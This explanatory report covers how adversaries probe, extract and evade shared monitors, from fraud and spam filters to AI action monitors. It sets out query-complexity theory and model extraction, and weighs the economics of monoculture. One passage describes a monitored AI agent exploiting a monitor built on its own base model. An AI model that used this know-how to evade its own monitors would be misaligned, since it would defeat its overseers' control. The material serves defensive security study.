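# How adversaries probe and learn the boundaries of widely shared AI monitors

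## What a shared monitor is and how an adversary can learn about it

A monitor is a model or filter that reads inputs, messages, transactions or actions and flags the suspicious ones. Shops and banks use monitors to check card payments, email providers use them to check incoming mail, and AI developers use them to check what people ask a chatbot and what an AI agent does with its tools. Many institutions buy the service from a vendor, download a published model, or adapt a model that somebody else trained instead of building their own. As a result, many of them use the same monitor or a close variant of it, which is called a shared monitor. An adversary who learns what a shared monitor lets through at one institution may also have learned what it lets through at the others.

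In 2003, security researchers warned that a single exploit could compromise a network of computers running identical software. The corresponding term for decisions made by models is algorithmic monoculture, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) defines as the tendency of models with common components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs. A monoculture can form even when every institution chooses sensibly, because the model that is best for each one individually may leave them all worse off if they all use it.

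### Scores, thresholds and the decision boundary

A typical monitor computes a score and compares it with a threshold. For example, the payments company Stripe has a fraud monitor called Radar. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar uses hundreds of risk factors and data from all the businesses on Stripe's network to give each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe treats a score of 65 or more as elevated risk and 75 or more as high risk, and it blocks high-risk payments.

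Such a monitor can block a legitimate payment (a false alarm) or let a fraudulent one through (a miss). Engineers track the share of legitimate payments blocked (the false positive rate) and the share of fraudulent payments caught (recall). Moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other.

An invented monitor with only two features makes the geometry visible. Suppose the score is 6 points for every hundred dollars of the payment plus 9 points for every attempt on the same card in the past hour, and the monitor blocks anything that scores 75 or more. A $900 payment on the third attempt scores 54 + 27 = 81, and the monitor blocks it. A $700 payment on the third attempt scores 42 + 27 = 69 and passes. On a chart with the amount along one axis and the number of attempts along the other, a straight line separates the blocked payments from the rest:

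6 × (amount in hundreds of dollars) + 9 × (attempts) = 75

That line is the decision boundary. A thief who gets the same $900 through on the second attempt, at 54 + 18 = 72, has committed evasion, which means changing a harmful input so that it passes while still serving its purpose. A probe is a payment sent mainly to find out how the monitor responds. If the $900 and $700 payments are probes, they show that at three attempts the boundary lies somewhere between those two amounts. With hundreds of features the boundary becomes a curved surface, but an adversary still learns about it by finding inputs on each side.

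Lowering the threshold to 65 moves the line towards the origin without changing its slope. The monitor now also blocks the $700 payment, which is correct if a thief sent it but a false alarm if it came from a customer who mistyped a security code twice. Institutions that share a monitor can use the same scores but set different thresholds. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* lets businesses maximise protection, maximise revenue, balance the two or set a custom threshold. A further control blocks more payments while an account is under attack and relaxes afterwards. Stripe is also phasing out the default rule based on the single risk score in favour of these settings, which rely on separate models. In the invented example, two shops with different thresholds have parallel boundaries. Someone who has learned at one shop how the monitor weighs amount against attempts also knows this for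 the other, but still has to find out where the other shop's line is.

### Degrees of sharing

Monitors are shared most closely when they have identical weights, the numbers set inside a model by training. Each institution or user's device runs its own copy, as with the phishing filter in the Chrome browser. All copies have the same boundary unless an operator changes the threshold.

A hosted vendor service such as Radar runs one model on the vendor's machines, and clients send it their cases. Apart from thresholds, the boundary is again the same for every client. But here the clients never have the weights, the vendor can change the model for all of them at once, and every query arrives in one place.

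Sharing is looser when institutions start from the same base model, a large general-purpose model that each trains further on its own examples. The resulting monitors have different weights and boundaries, but they may keep blind spots from the base model.

Monitors can also share a teacher. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and the two need not have the same architecture or come from the same company. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers distilled it into Qwen and Llama models. They also cite community versions of open models from five developers, all trained on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. This kind of sharing is hard to detect from outside because distillation can pass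 on traits that are invisible in the training data. An institution that buys monitors from two companies for diversity could therefore end up with two students of the same teacher.

One way to measure how much these more loosely related monitors have in common is to count correlated errors, meaning how often two models make mistakes on the same inputs beyond what would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure aimed at attacks, called systemic adversarial robustness (SAR). It is the smallest number of distinct attack inputs that together defeat a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool. For example, in a pool of twenty monitors with a chosen share of 85 percent, seventeen have to fail. If a single input defeats seventeen of them, SAR is 1/20, or 0.05. If every monitor needs its own input, SAR is 17/20, or 0.85.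 SAR measures only how much weaknesses overlap, so twenty weak monitors with unrelated flaws would still get a high score.

### Ways of learning about a monitor

An adversary who holds a copy of the monitor can learn the most. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the model completely, black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing beyond its answers, and gray-box in between. If the weights are readable, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows the small change to an input that lowers the monitor's score fastest. Even if the weights are encrypted, the attacker can query the copy any number of times, as *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) points out. Nobody else can notice these queries unless the copy reports back to its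 maker.

Adversaries can get copies of a model in various ways. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reviews a case in which a misconfigured server exposed source code and credentials of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, enough for an intruder to download information about its models. In another case, from 2018, two fraudsters in China fed synthetic faces to a recognition app on a phone they controlled. Nothing seems to have limited the number of tries, and the pair went on to issue fake tax invoices under the identities they had created. They could do this without seeing inside the model because they had it in their own hands and faced no penalty for failed attempts.

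An adversary learns less by querying a hosted service, and how much less depends on whether the service returns only a verdict, a verdict with a few confidence scores, or a score for every category. Suya and colleagues compared attacks on image classifiers with up to 100,000 queries allowed, and found that an attack using only the verdict mostly beat attacks that also used the top confidence score. The extra score should help an attacker, and they read the result as a sign that attacks designed for services that return only a few scores are immature. The result also suggests that hiding the scores while still returning verdicts may give a vendor little protection.

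The vendor, however, can notice probing, because queries pass through its machines, where it can log them, charge for them, limit them and look for patterns. It may not do so. Three of the four cases that Eykholt and colleagues review involved a model open to queries, and they found no discussion of monitoring or logging in any of the three. Attackers also face practical obstacles. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query attacks work less well against commercial cloud services than the research literature had suggested.

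Many adversaries get no answer from the monitor and see only what happens next, such as a failed payment, a closed account or malware that goes silent. These outcomes are ambiguous, and institutions can make them more so. Stripe tells merchants to show the same generic decline whether they suspect fraud or the card is lost, stolen or on a block list, so the payer cannot tell which reason applied. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, combines several layers of models and ordinary rules and produces its result after a delay, so a spammer who loses an account does not know which layer or which post was responsible. Network intrusion monitors are even less accessible because, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes, their designers never meant outsiders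 to query them. Learning from outcomes is also riskier per attempt, because each probe is a real offence that the institution under attack can see, and it could lose the adversary a card, an account or a foothold in a network.

The remaining route is to practise on a similar model and then try the successful inputs on the target. An input that works against both models is said to transfer. According to Suya and colleagues, transfer depends on how similar the two decision boundaries are, at least in the region that matters, and on how well the attacker's method finds inputs that generalise. The target's operator can't see the practice attempts, but the attacker learns only what the two models have in common, and doesn't know which parts those are until they try an input on the target. Looser degrees of sharing matter here because a public base model, or another student of the same teacher,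 may be a good practice target for a monitor that the attacker has never used.

Attackers can combine these routes. The email security company Proofpoint used to attach its model's scores to the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent it many emails, collected the scores, trained a stand-in model on them and used that model to design messages that got past the real one. Researchers at Kaspersky did much the same in an exercise against their own company's malware detector, using only its verdicts of malicious or harmless. Building a working copy from a model's answers is called model extraction. Once attackers have the copy, they can study it without sending queries that the vendor could notice.

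Extraction and evasion leave the monitor unchanged, but in poisoning, the third main type of attack in the literature, the attacker moves the boundary by corrupting the data from which the model learns. This is a real possibility for monitors that keep learning in use, and Radar, for example, takes in feedback from merchants about which payments were fraudulent. Poisoning requires different access and different defences, and is outside the scope here.

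### The adversaries

Criminals are the best-documented adversaries of deployed monitors. Many are persistent attackers, who can repeat an attempt until it succeeds and pay to replace a card or account that gets blocked. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that US state agencies used for unemployment claims. The attempts involved masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors say that in a later case a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company's checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These attackers needed no mathematics, and Apruzzese and colleagues found no attacks that relied on gradients when they searched a public database of AI incidents. They expect a real attacker to use the easiest method that works. Laboratory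 attacks therefore show what an adversary could learn, which may be much more than most try to learn.

Ordinary users who want to get past a monitor far outnumber criminals. They include customers whose honest payments were blocked and people who reword a request after a chatbot's filter refuses it. Each makes a few attempts, usually under their own name, and sees only the outcome, though people can tell one another what worked. Their retries can make criminals harder to detect, because an honest second attempt and a probe can look the same in a log.

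Insiders have a different kind of access to a monitor, but that access alone does not show them what the monitor does. Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack in which a nurse or doctor hides an improper look at a patient's file from the hospital's monitor by making other, innocent-looking requests. These covering requests succeeded every time when the attacker had the full access log, but only 25 percent of the time when the attacker had partial knowledge. Even partial knowledge meant knowing about some 24,700 requests a week, whereas a physician working all seven days would see about 140 patients.

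A monitored AI agent is also an insider. It may have no way to query its monitor and may see only that some of its actions fail. But if its developer built the agent and the monitor on the same base model, the agent already has something like the practice model that a human attacker would have to find. Many copies of an agent can also run at once, and if one copy can exploit a weakness, the others probably can too.

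Sharing a monitor could help or hinder each of these adversaries. When identical copies run on private machines, a criminal can practice on one unseen and then use what works everywhere else. A hosted service offers the same reward, but it also collects the probes against every client in a single record, which might reveal a pattern too faint for any one bank to notice. With separate models built from a common ancestor, an attack that works on one may not work on all of them, and there may be no common record of probes. For each degree of sharing, we need evidence on whether the boundary becomes easier to learn, whether knowing it becomes more rewarding, and whether probing becomes easier to detect.

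## Theory: how many queries it takes to find an input that passes

An attacker who can only submit inputs and see which ones a monitor flags needs just one harmful input that passes and still serves its purpose, so they do not have to learn the whole decision boundary. Lowd and Meek (2005) stated this problem mathematically in *Adversarial Learning*, and much of the later theory builds on their version. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly.

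### The attacker's problem

The monitor takes a list of n features and either flags the input or lets it pass. The attacker has an ideal input, such as the spam email that makes the best sales pitch, and every departure from it has a cost. Lowd and Meek mostly consider linear costs, in which each feature has a price per unit of change:

cost = sum over all features of price × |new value − ideal value|

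A spammer might give a high weight to removing the product's name and a low weight to adding an irrelevant word. If the features are words and every weight is 1, the total weight of the changes is the number of words added or removed.

The attacker starts with one flagged example and one passing example, and can ask for a yes-or-no verdict on any other input. The passing example may be useless to the attacker, like an ordinary email that gets through a spam filter but sells nothing. The attacker wants a passing input whose cost is at most k times the minimum, where k might be 2 or 1.01. Lowd and Meek count the attack as efficient if the number of queries is at most polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the numbers that describe the monitor and the two examples. If the number of queries grows with the square of the number of features, doubling the features quadruples the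 queries, whereas with exponential growth a few extra features can double the queries.

This is usually easier than learning the boundary, because the same input can pass and serve the attacker well under many different boundaries. The attacker can stop once an input is good enough under every monitor that fits the answers so far, even if those monitors give different verdicts on almost everything else. But it can still be hard. Lowd and Meek describe a monitor that passes only two inputs, where the attacker starts with the one that serves it less well. Verdicts on other inputs don't help find the better one, so the attacker has to guess or try an exponential number of possibilities.

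### A worked example

Suppose a monitor computes the score 4a + 2b + c and flags anything above 8. The attacker's ideal input is (1.5, 1, 2), which scores 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, and a unit change in any feature is equally undesirable to the attacker. To lower the score by 2, the attacker could lower a by 0.5, b by 1 or c by 2. Splitting the change across features would take more than 0.5 in total, because a unit change in a lowers the score most. The best passing input is therefore (1, 1, 2), a change of 0.5 from the ideal. If a unit change in a were ten times as undesirable as one in b or c, the best choice would be to lower b by 1.

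The attacker does not know the weights but can find each crossing point by repeated halving. If a change of 2 is known to be enough, the attacker tries 1, then 0.5 or 1.5 depending on the verdict, and so on. Each query halves the remaining range, so searching a range of 2 to within 0.01 takes

log₂(2 ÷ 0.01) = log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6, or 8 queries

for each feature and 24 in all. Precision is cheap: getting to within 0.0001 would take only 7 more queries per feature.

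The attacker can also work out the whole boundary from the 24 answers, because changes of about 0.5, 1 and 2 show that the weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. An attacker who only wants the smallest change that passes can stop much earlier. After 8 queries on a, the crossing point must lie between 0.492 and 0.5. The attacker then tries lowering b alone by 0.492 and c alone by 0.492, and the monitor flags both inputs. Neither feature offers a smaller change that passes, so 10 queries are enough instead of 24. The attacker still has only a rough idea of how the monitor weighs b and c.

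### Linear monitors and the spam test

For linear monitors with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker with linear costs can always find a passing input whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, however small ε is. The proof resembles the example, except that the attacker starts out knowing less. The attacker changes the flagged input into the passing one, one feature at a time. The verdict must flip within n queries, and the feature whose change flips it must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then searches from a point close to the boundary to measure the other weights relative to that one. The lowest-cost change always uses only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, so one more search along that feature finds how far to change it.

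Halving does not work when features are yes-or-no, such as whether an email contains a given word. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is then NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Lowd and Meek showed this using the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. A feature with a tiny weight can change the verdict only if some of the other weights add up exactly to the threshold.

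If all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a passing email with at most twice the minimum number of changes from the ideal email. The attacker starts with any email that passes and lists how it differs from the ideal one. They then undo any change that isn't needed, and replace two changes with one wherever the result still passes. When neither step is possible, the email is within the limit. Otherwise, some other passing email would have fewer than half as many changes, and its most helpful change would do more than the current email's two least helpful changes combined, so the attacker could still replace those two with it.

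Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Each filter used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The simulated spammer knew only a list of English words and could see whether each test email got through. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

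| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most frequent | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most frequent | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
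| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median attack's cost was 10 to 17 percent above the optimum, and the worst was 50 percent above, well within the guarantee. A short word list was nearly as good as a long one and needed far fewer queries. The maximum entropy filter was easier to beat because it had more features with large weights, so a few words could change its score more. These figures exclude runs that could not start because no exchange of words in the body of the email changed the verdict. That happened in 16.3 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 percent against maximum entropy, though Lowd and Meek thought that starting from a different pair of emails would probably have worked.

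The median works out at roughly 5 to 25 queries per word on the list. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer who knew the field could use far fewer queries. Sending 9,000 emails to a test account is much more practical than making 9,000 card payments.

### Curved boundaries

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to monitors whose flagged region or passing region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. An anomaly detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal traffic has a convex passing region. A monitor that flags an input only when it meets several linear conditions at once has a convex flagged region.

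If costs are linear, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped body around the ideal input, with two corners for each feature, one for raising that feature alone and one for lowering it. If the flagged region is convex and the monitor flags every corner, it also flags everything in between, so nothing passes at a cost of C or less. If any corner passes, the attacker has an input at that cost. By adjusting C and testing again, the attacker closes in on the minimum cost. With 1,000 features and 8 rounds, this takes at most 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a version that uses fewer queries, and prove that in the worst case no method can use fewer queries than there are features.

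A convex passing region can touch the diamond at a point between the diamond's corners, so testing the corners is not enough. Nelson and colleagues instead use random walks inside the passing region, and the number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. This growth is polynomial, but 1,000 features would require around 10¹⁵ queries, more than any attacker could send to a real service.

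The way the attacker measures cost can matter just as much. Suppose the flagged region is convex but cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal input. The inputs within a given cost now form a ball, and in high dimensions it takes an enormous number of flagged points to enclose a ball closely. Nelson and colleagues prove that getting within a factor of 1 + ε can take at least

[(1 + ε)² ÷ ((1 + ε)² − 1)] raised to the power (n − 2)/2

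queries. For a factor of 2, the bracket is 4/3. That gives about 1.3 million queries for 100 features and about 10⁶² for 1,000. But an attacker who accepts a cost about 32 times the minimum (the square root of 1,000) can go back to testing the corners. The exponential bound therefore protects a monitor only against attackers who insist on a nearly optimal input. A criminal who is satisfied with any version that works may need far fewer queries.

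None of these attacks reconstructs the boundary. Nelson and colleagues point out that reconstructing it would take exponentially many queries for convex regions in general, even in cases where a few thousand are enough to find a passing input close to the one the attacker wanted to send.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, argue that attackers can copy the monitors used in practice, whatever the shape of their boundary. If the defender has an efficient algorithm that can learn a good classifier from labelled examples, the attacker can run the same algorithm on examples labelled by the defender's monitor. The attacker's task is easier in one respect, because at least one classifier, the monitor itself, is known to fit those labels perfectly. However, the argument assumes that the algorithm works for any distribution of data, which is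 a stronger requirement than having trained one good monitor. The copy is also only guaranteed to be accurate on typical inputs, so it may be wrong about the rare harmful inputs that the monitor misses.

### Neural networks

For neural networks, finding the smallest change that alters the verdict is hard even for someone who has the weights. This problem was already known to be NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) adds that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the minimum, where n is now the number of neurons. For a million neurons that factor is about 14. As with the straight-line costs above, this result concerns guaranteed near-optimal answers in the worst case, and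 does not stop attackers from finding changes that are good enough.

Learning an entire network from queries can also be hard. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, ReLU networks of a small fixed depth can compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. Under those assumptions, no efficient method can learn all networks of that depth from queries. Attackers can learn many shallower networks efficiently. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives a polynomial-time method for every network with one hidden layer, and *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives one for many networks with two hidden layers.

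The networks in the hardness proofs have a cryptographic function built into them, and ordinary training may not produce anything so difficult. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) recovered all 935,370 parameters of a trained image classifier with four hidden layers, using only its final labels. The best earlier label-only method would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps. The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can work out the weights layer by layer from the positions and angles of these bends.

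Carlini and colleagues held that the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially, except in cases that are unlikely in normally trained networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disagree in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* In accurate trained networks, they found neurons that were almost always on, so the bends that would reveal their weights were very hard to reach. The number of queries needed to see such a neuron switch grew exponentially with depth, and ignoring even one of these neurons caused errors that stopped the attack. Their partial remedy infers the missing information from the next layer and produces a copy whose outputs match the original's except in extremely rare cases. The dispute is about networks that accept any list of numbers as input, which lets the attacker make tiny adjustments that are not possible with monitors that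 read text.

Evasion doesn't require copying the network, so these results do not settle how many queries an evader needs. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) addresses that question directly. Its attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm and the kind of data, but not the particular training examples. After a limited number of queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for altering inputs. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the monitor could cause.

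Głuch and Urbanke's main lower bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can distinguish at most 2^q situations, and so can choose among at most 2^q plans. If every plan works against only one in a million of the monitors that training might have produced, a reliable attacker needs about 20 queries, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The bound is higher when training could have produced many very different boundaries. On one simple task, they prove that attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each input like the closest training example, takes a number of queries proportional to the size of its training set. Attacking a straight-line classifier on the same task takes only a handful, however much data it was trained on.

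Głuch and Urbanke note that an attacker who knows the training data, and any random choices made during training, can reproduce the monitor and so needs no queries. If an institution builds its monitor by slightly adapting a public base model, the only uncertainty about the boundary comes from that adaptation, and the attacker needs queries only to resolve it.

Newer results also link the number of queries to structure that an attacker can exploit. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) derives bounds for attacks that see only labels, assuming that features that should move in the same direction lie together in blocks. A search that starts from a pattern of changes then needs fewer queries than one that repeatedly splits the features in half, provided that each block overlaps only a few of the pattern's uniform stretches. In *What Response Marginals Miss*,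 Hwang and Seok (2026) studied the search for a working backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a tampered model misclassify inputs. They constructed two families of H possible models each, with the same success rate for every model and trigger and the same overall mix of labels returned for each query. Yet the number of queries required was proportional to log H in one family and to H in the other, or roughly ten versus roughly a thousand when there are a thousand candidates. They confirmed the predicted numbers on trained image classifiers. A vendor therefore cannot work out how many queries an attacker will need from success rates and answer statistics alone.

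### How well the assumptions hold

Lowd and Meek, like Nelson and colleagues, assume that the monitor stays fixed during the search. Suppose that the operator in the worked example lowers the threshold from 8 to 7.5 after the attacker has finished. The input (1, 1, 2) scores 8, so the monitor now flags it. The passing inputs that need the least change are the most fragile because they lie on the boundary. But if the weights are unchanged, the attacker still knows that a is the best feature to lower, and needs only one more search to find that the change must now be 0.625. Retraining that alters the weights would invalidate more of what the attacker learned. The attacker could also have made a larger change from the start, so that the input would still pass after small updates.

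Halving also depends on correct answers. If the monitor in the example wrongly passed a test at a change of 0.25, the search would settle there, and the monitor would flag the final input. Repeating queries can correct occasional mistakes, but Vorobeychik and Li show that an attacker can only imperfectly copy a monitor that switches randomly between classifiers. For language models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves that the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the information each answer reveals, even when replies are partly random. A delayed account closure, like those on Facebook, may reveal very little.

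The theory also counts every query equally, whether or not the monitor flags it. The monitor flags 21 of the 24 queries in the worked example, and in practice an attacker can lose a card or an account over a flagged query. An attacker with a private copy of the monitor avoids all of these problems, at least until the next update. Identical copies on users' own machines fit the theorems' assumptions more closely than any other form of sharing.

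The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the features and can set them freely, which does not hold for monitors that read text with a language model. Lowd and Meek's spammer had a list of words that the filter counted separately, but a language model reads each word in context, so the effect of changing one word depends on the others. The score is not a weighted sum, and there is no reason to expect the flagged or passing region to be convex. The damage that edits do to the attacker's message can't be found by adding up the damage from each, because two harmless-looking edits may together ruin an instruction that would have survived either one. Nelson and colleagues add that a query has to be a real object, such as an email, and that constructing one with chosen feature values is generally hard. An attacker can still reword a message and try again, but has no guarantee of getting close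 to the least damaged version that passes in any particular number of queries. The operator has no guarantee either that the search will take many queries, since the lower bounds concern worst cases and nearly optimal inputs.

The theory fits monitors of agent actions even less well. The verdict on an action may depend on everything the agent did before it, so submitting the same action twice can amount to two different queries. Some actions cannot be undone, and a test that passes may already have caused the harm. If the agent sees only that an action failed, it may not be able to tell whether the monitor blocked it or the tool broke. Of the four assumptions, only the assumption that the monitor stays fixed is likely to hold, and only until the operator changes the monitor's model, instructions or threshold.

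## Theory: when sharing a monitor makes an attack worth more

An attacker needs the same number of queries however many institutions use a monitor, but success is worth more when more institutions use it. The economic argument against shared monitors starts from this difference and has three premises: the effort needed to learn the boundary is fixed, the attacker can reuse that knowledge at every institution that shares the monitor, and the attacker can reuse it faster than defenders can repair the monitor.

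### The fixed-cost argument

A cost is fixed if it stays the same however often someone uses what it paid for. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply this idea to exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of a software flaw:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

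This explains why criminals seldom target rarely used software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

Attacking a monitor takes probes, the cards or accounts that probing uses up, and the attacker's time. The amount needed is the same whether one bank uses the monitor or forty do. For software, *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a RAND Corporation study in which the median exploit took 22 days to develop. The paper also treats market share as a multiplier, so one working exploit for a program on half of all reachable machines exposes half of them. *Strategic Remote Attestation* (2021) makes the same assumption in a game between an attacker and the defender of internet-connected devices. The attacker develops an exploit once for each class of device and can then attack more devices of that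 class without further development.

Reuse is certain only when institutions run identical models with the same threshold and no other checks. With looser sharing, it depends on transfer.

The premise about repair has some support from software. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe attackers who keep using an old exploit until it no longer pays, because a new one has a large upfront cost. If N systems exist, a share θ of them has the flaw, and owners repair them at rate λ, the number still vulnerable after time t is

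N × θ × e^(−λt)

If each vulnerable system earns the attacker r per year, the attacker's total earnings over time, ignoring interest, are r × N × θ ÷ λ. Doubling the number of institutions that share a flaw therefore doubles what the attacker can earn, unless repair also becomes twice as fast.

Allodi and colleagues tested their model on two million attack records that the security company Symantec had collected by 2013. In about 20 percent of cases, attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. The researchers could not tell individual attackers apart, and they acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern. They also assume in their model that keeping an old exploit working costs almost nothing. That may not hold for a monitor whose operator retrains it every week, since the attacker would have to keep relearning the boundary.

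### An illustration

Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 to learn a monitor's boundary, earns $2,000 from each success, and succeeds 10 times at each institution before that institution repairs its monitor. These numbers are invented, and we assume that trying a known attack at another institution is free.

| Arrangement | Cost of learning | Successes | Earnings | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
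| One institution | $50,000 | 10 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
| Forty share a monitor and repair separately | $50,000 | 400 | $800,000 | +$750,000 |
| Forty have unrelated monitors | $50,000 each | 10 each | $20,000 each | −$30,000 each |
| Forty share a monitor, pool reports and repair together after 10 successes in total | $50,000 | 10 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |

The attacker breaks even at 25 successes. If institutions repair separately, two that share a monitor are still safe, because the attacker loses $10,000. When a third joins them, the attacker makes $10,000. The third institution's choice of monitor therefore makes the other two worth attacking, even though it may have had good reasons for that choice.

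Partial diversity helps little in this example. If the forty institutions split evenly between two unrelated monitors, the attacker can learn both for $100,000 and still make a $700,000 profit. If all forty use different versions of one base model and the attack transfers to only 12 of them, the profit is $190,000. The attack becomes unprofitable only if diversity limits it to two institutions or fewer.

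Diversity also protects institutions only as long as learning a monitor is expensive. If it costs $10,000, even a single institution is worth attacking. The attacker then makes $400,000 from forty institutions with unrelated monitors and $790,000 from forty that share one, so sharing only about doubles the profit. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to affect software in this way, by finding easy flaws in thousands of little-used programs that were not worth a human attacker's time.

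Common repair depends on how quickly the institutions learn about successful attacks. Suppose the attacker succeeds five times a day and victims' reports take a week to arrive. By the time the institutions know about the first 10 successes, the attacker has had 35 more. The 45 successes bring in $90,000 and leave a profit of $40,000.

### The software monoculture debate

This argument is older than AI monitors. In September 2003, when Microsoft Windows accounted for 94 percent of consumer operating-system sales in the United States, seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on its dominance (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that worms such as Nimda and Slammer could spread from machine to machine because the next one was very likely to be running the same software. Spare computers protect against random failures, but not against an attack that can reach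 them all. The report recommended that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. Its publisher, a trade association, had warned about Microsoft's market power in earlier antitrust proceedings, but stated that the writers had reached their conclusions independently.

Slammer also shows how slow repair can be. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the worm struck, but many owners had not installed it. Geer and colleagues explain that some didn't know how, while others ran systems too important to risk breaking with a patch.

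In a published exchange, Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. He argued that organisations standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect in one. Businesses seem to have agreed. Despite the attention the report received, they were betting that diversification would cost more than it returned, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*.

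In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, identified three flaws in the original argument. First, computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%. Second, diversity is expensive, and experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. Third, a choice of two or three products provides far less diversity than the genes of a wild population, and an attacker who can enter a network through any of its parts will look for the weakest.

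The US Air Force faced the question in practice when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. A workshop of experts discussed the plan in 2007, and their findings appear in Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), which Ken Birman co-wrote. They found that the answer depends on the type of attack:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. A monoculture helps against them, because experts can prepare one setup carefully for everyone.
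- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes them worse, because every machine has the same flaws.
- Trust attacks exploit the trust between machines in a group. Diversity makes them easier, because the attacker can choose the weakest machine and move on from there.

The workshop participants expected configuration attacks to be the most common, but had no data to confirm this. They advised the Air Force to go ahead and to add automated diversity, in which a program randomly rearranges its internal layout on each machine. An exploit that relies on a particular layout then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) likewise concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

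All three types have rough counterparts among monitors. A bank can set its threshold badly, though a shared setup configured by experts might prevent this. The model can have a blind spot, and sharing the model gives every user the same blind spot. If banks trust transfers from one another, a thief can open an account at the bank with the weakest monitor and send money on from there. The closest equivalent of automated diversity would be giving each institution a randomly varied version of the same monitor.

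The analogy with worms is weaker. A worm turns each victim into a new attacker and can spread across the internet without anyone's help, but when a fraudulent payment passes at one bank, someone still has to submit it to the next. Shared monitors therefore do not by themselves create the kind of cascade that worried Geer and colleagues. The fixed-cost argument holds without a cascade, as long as an attacker is willing to repeat the attack.

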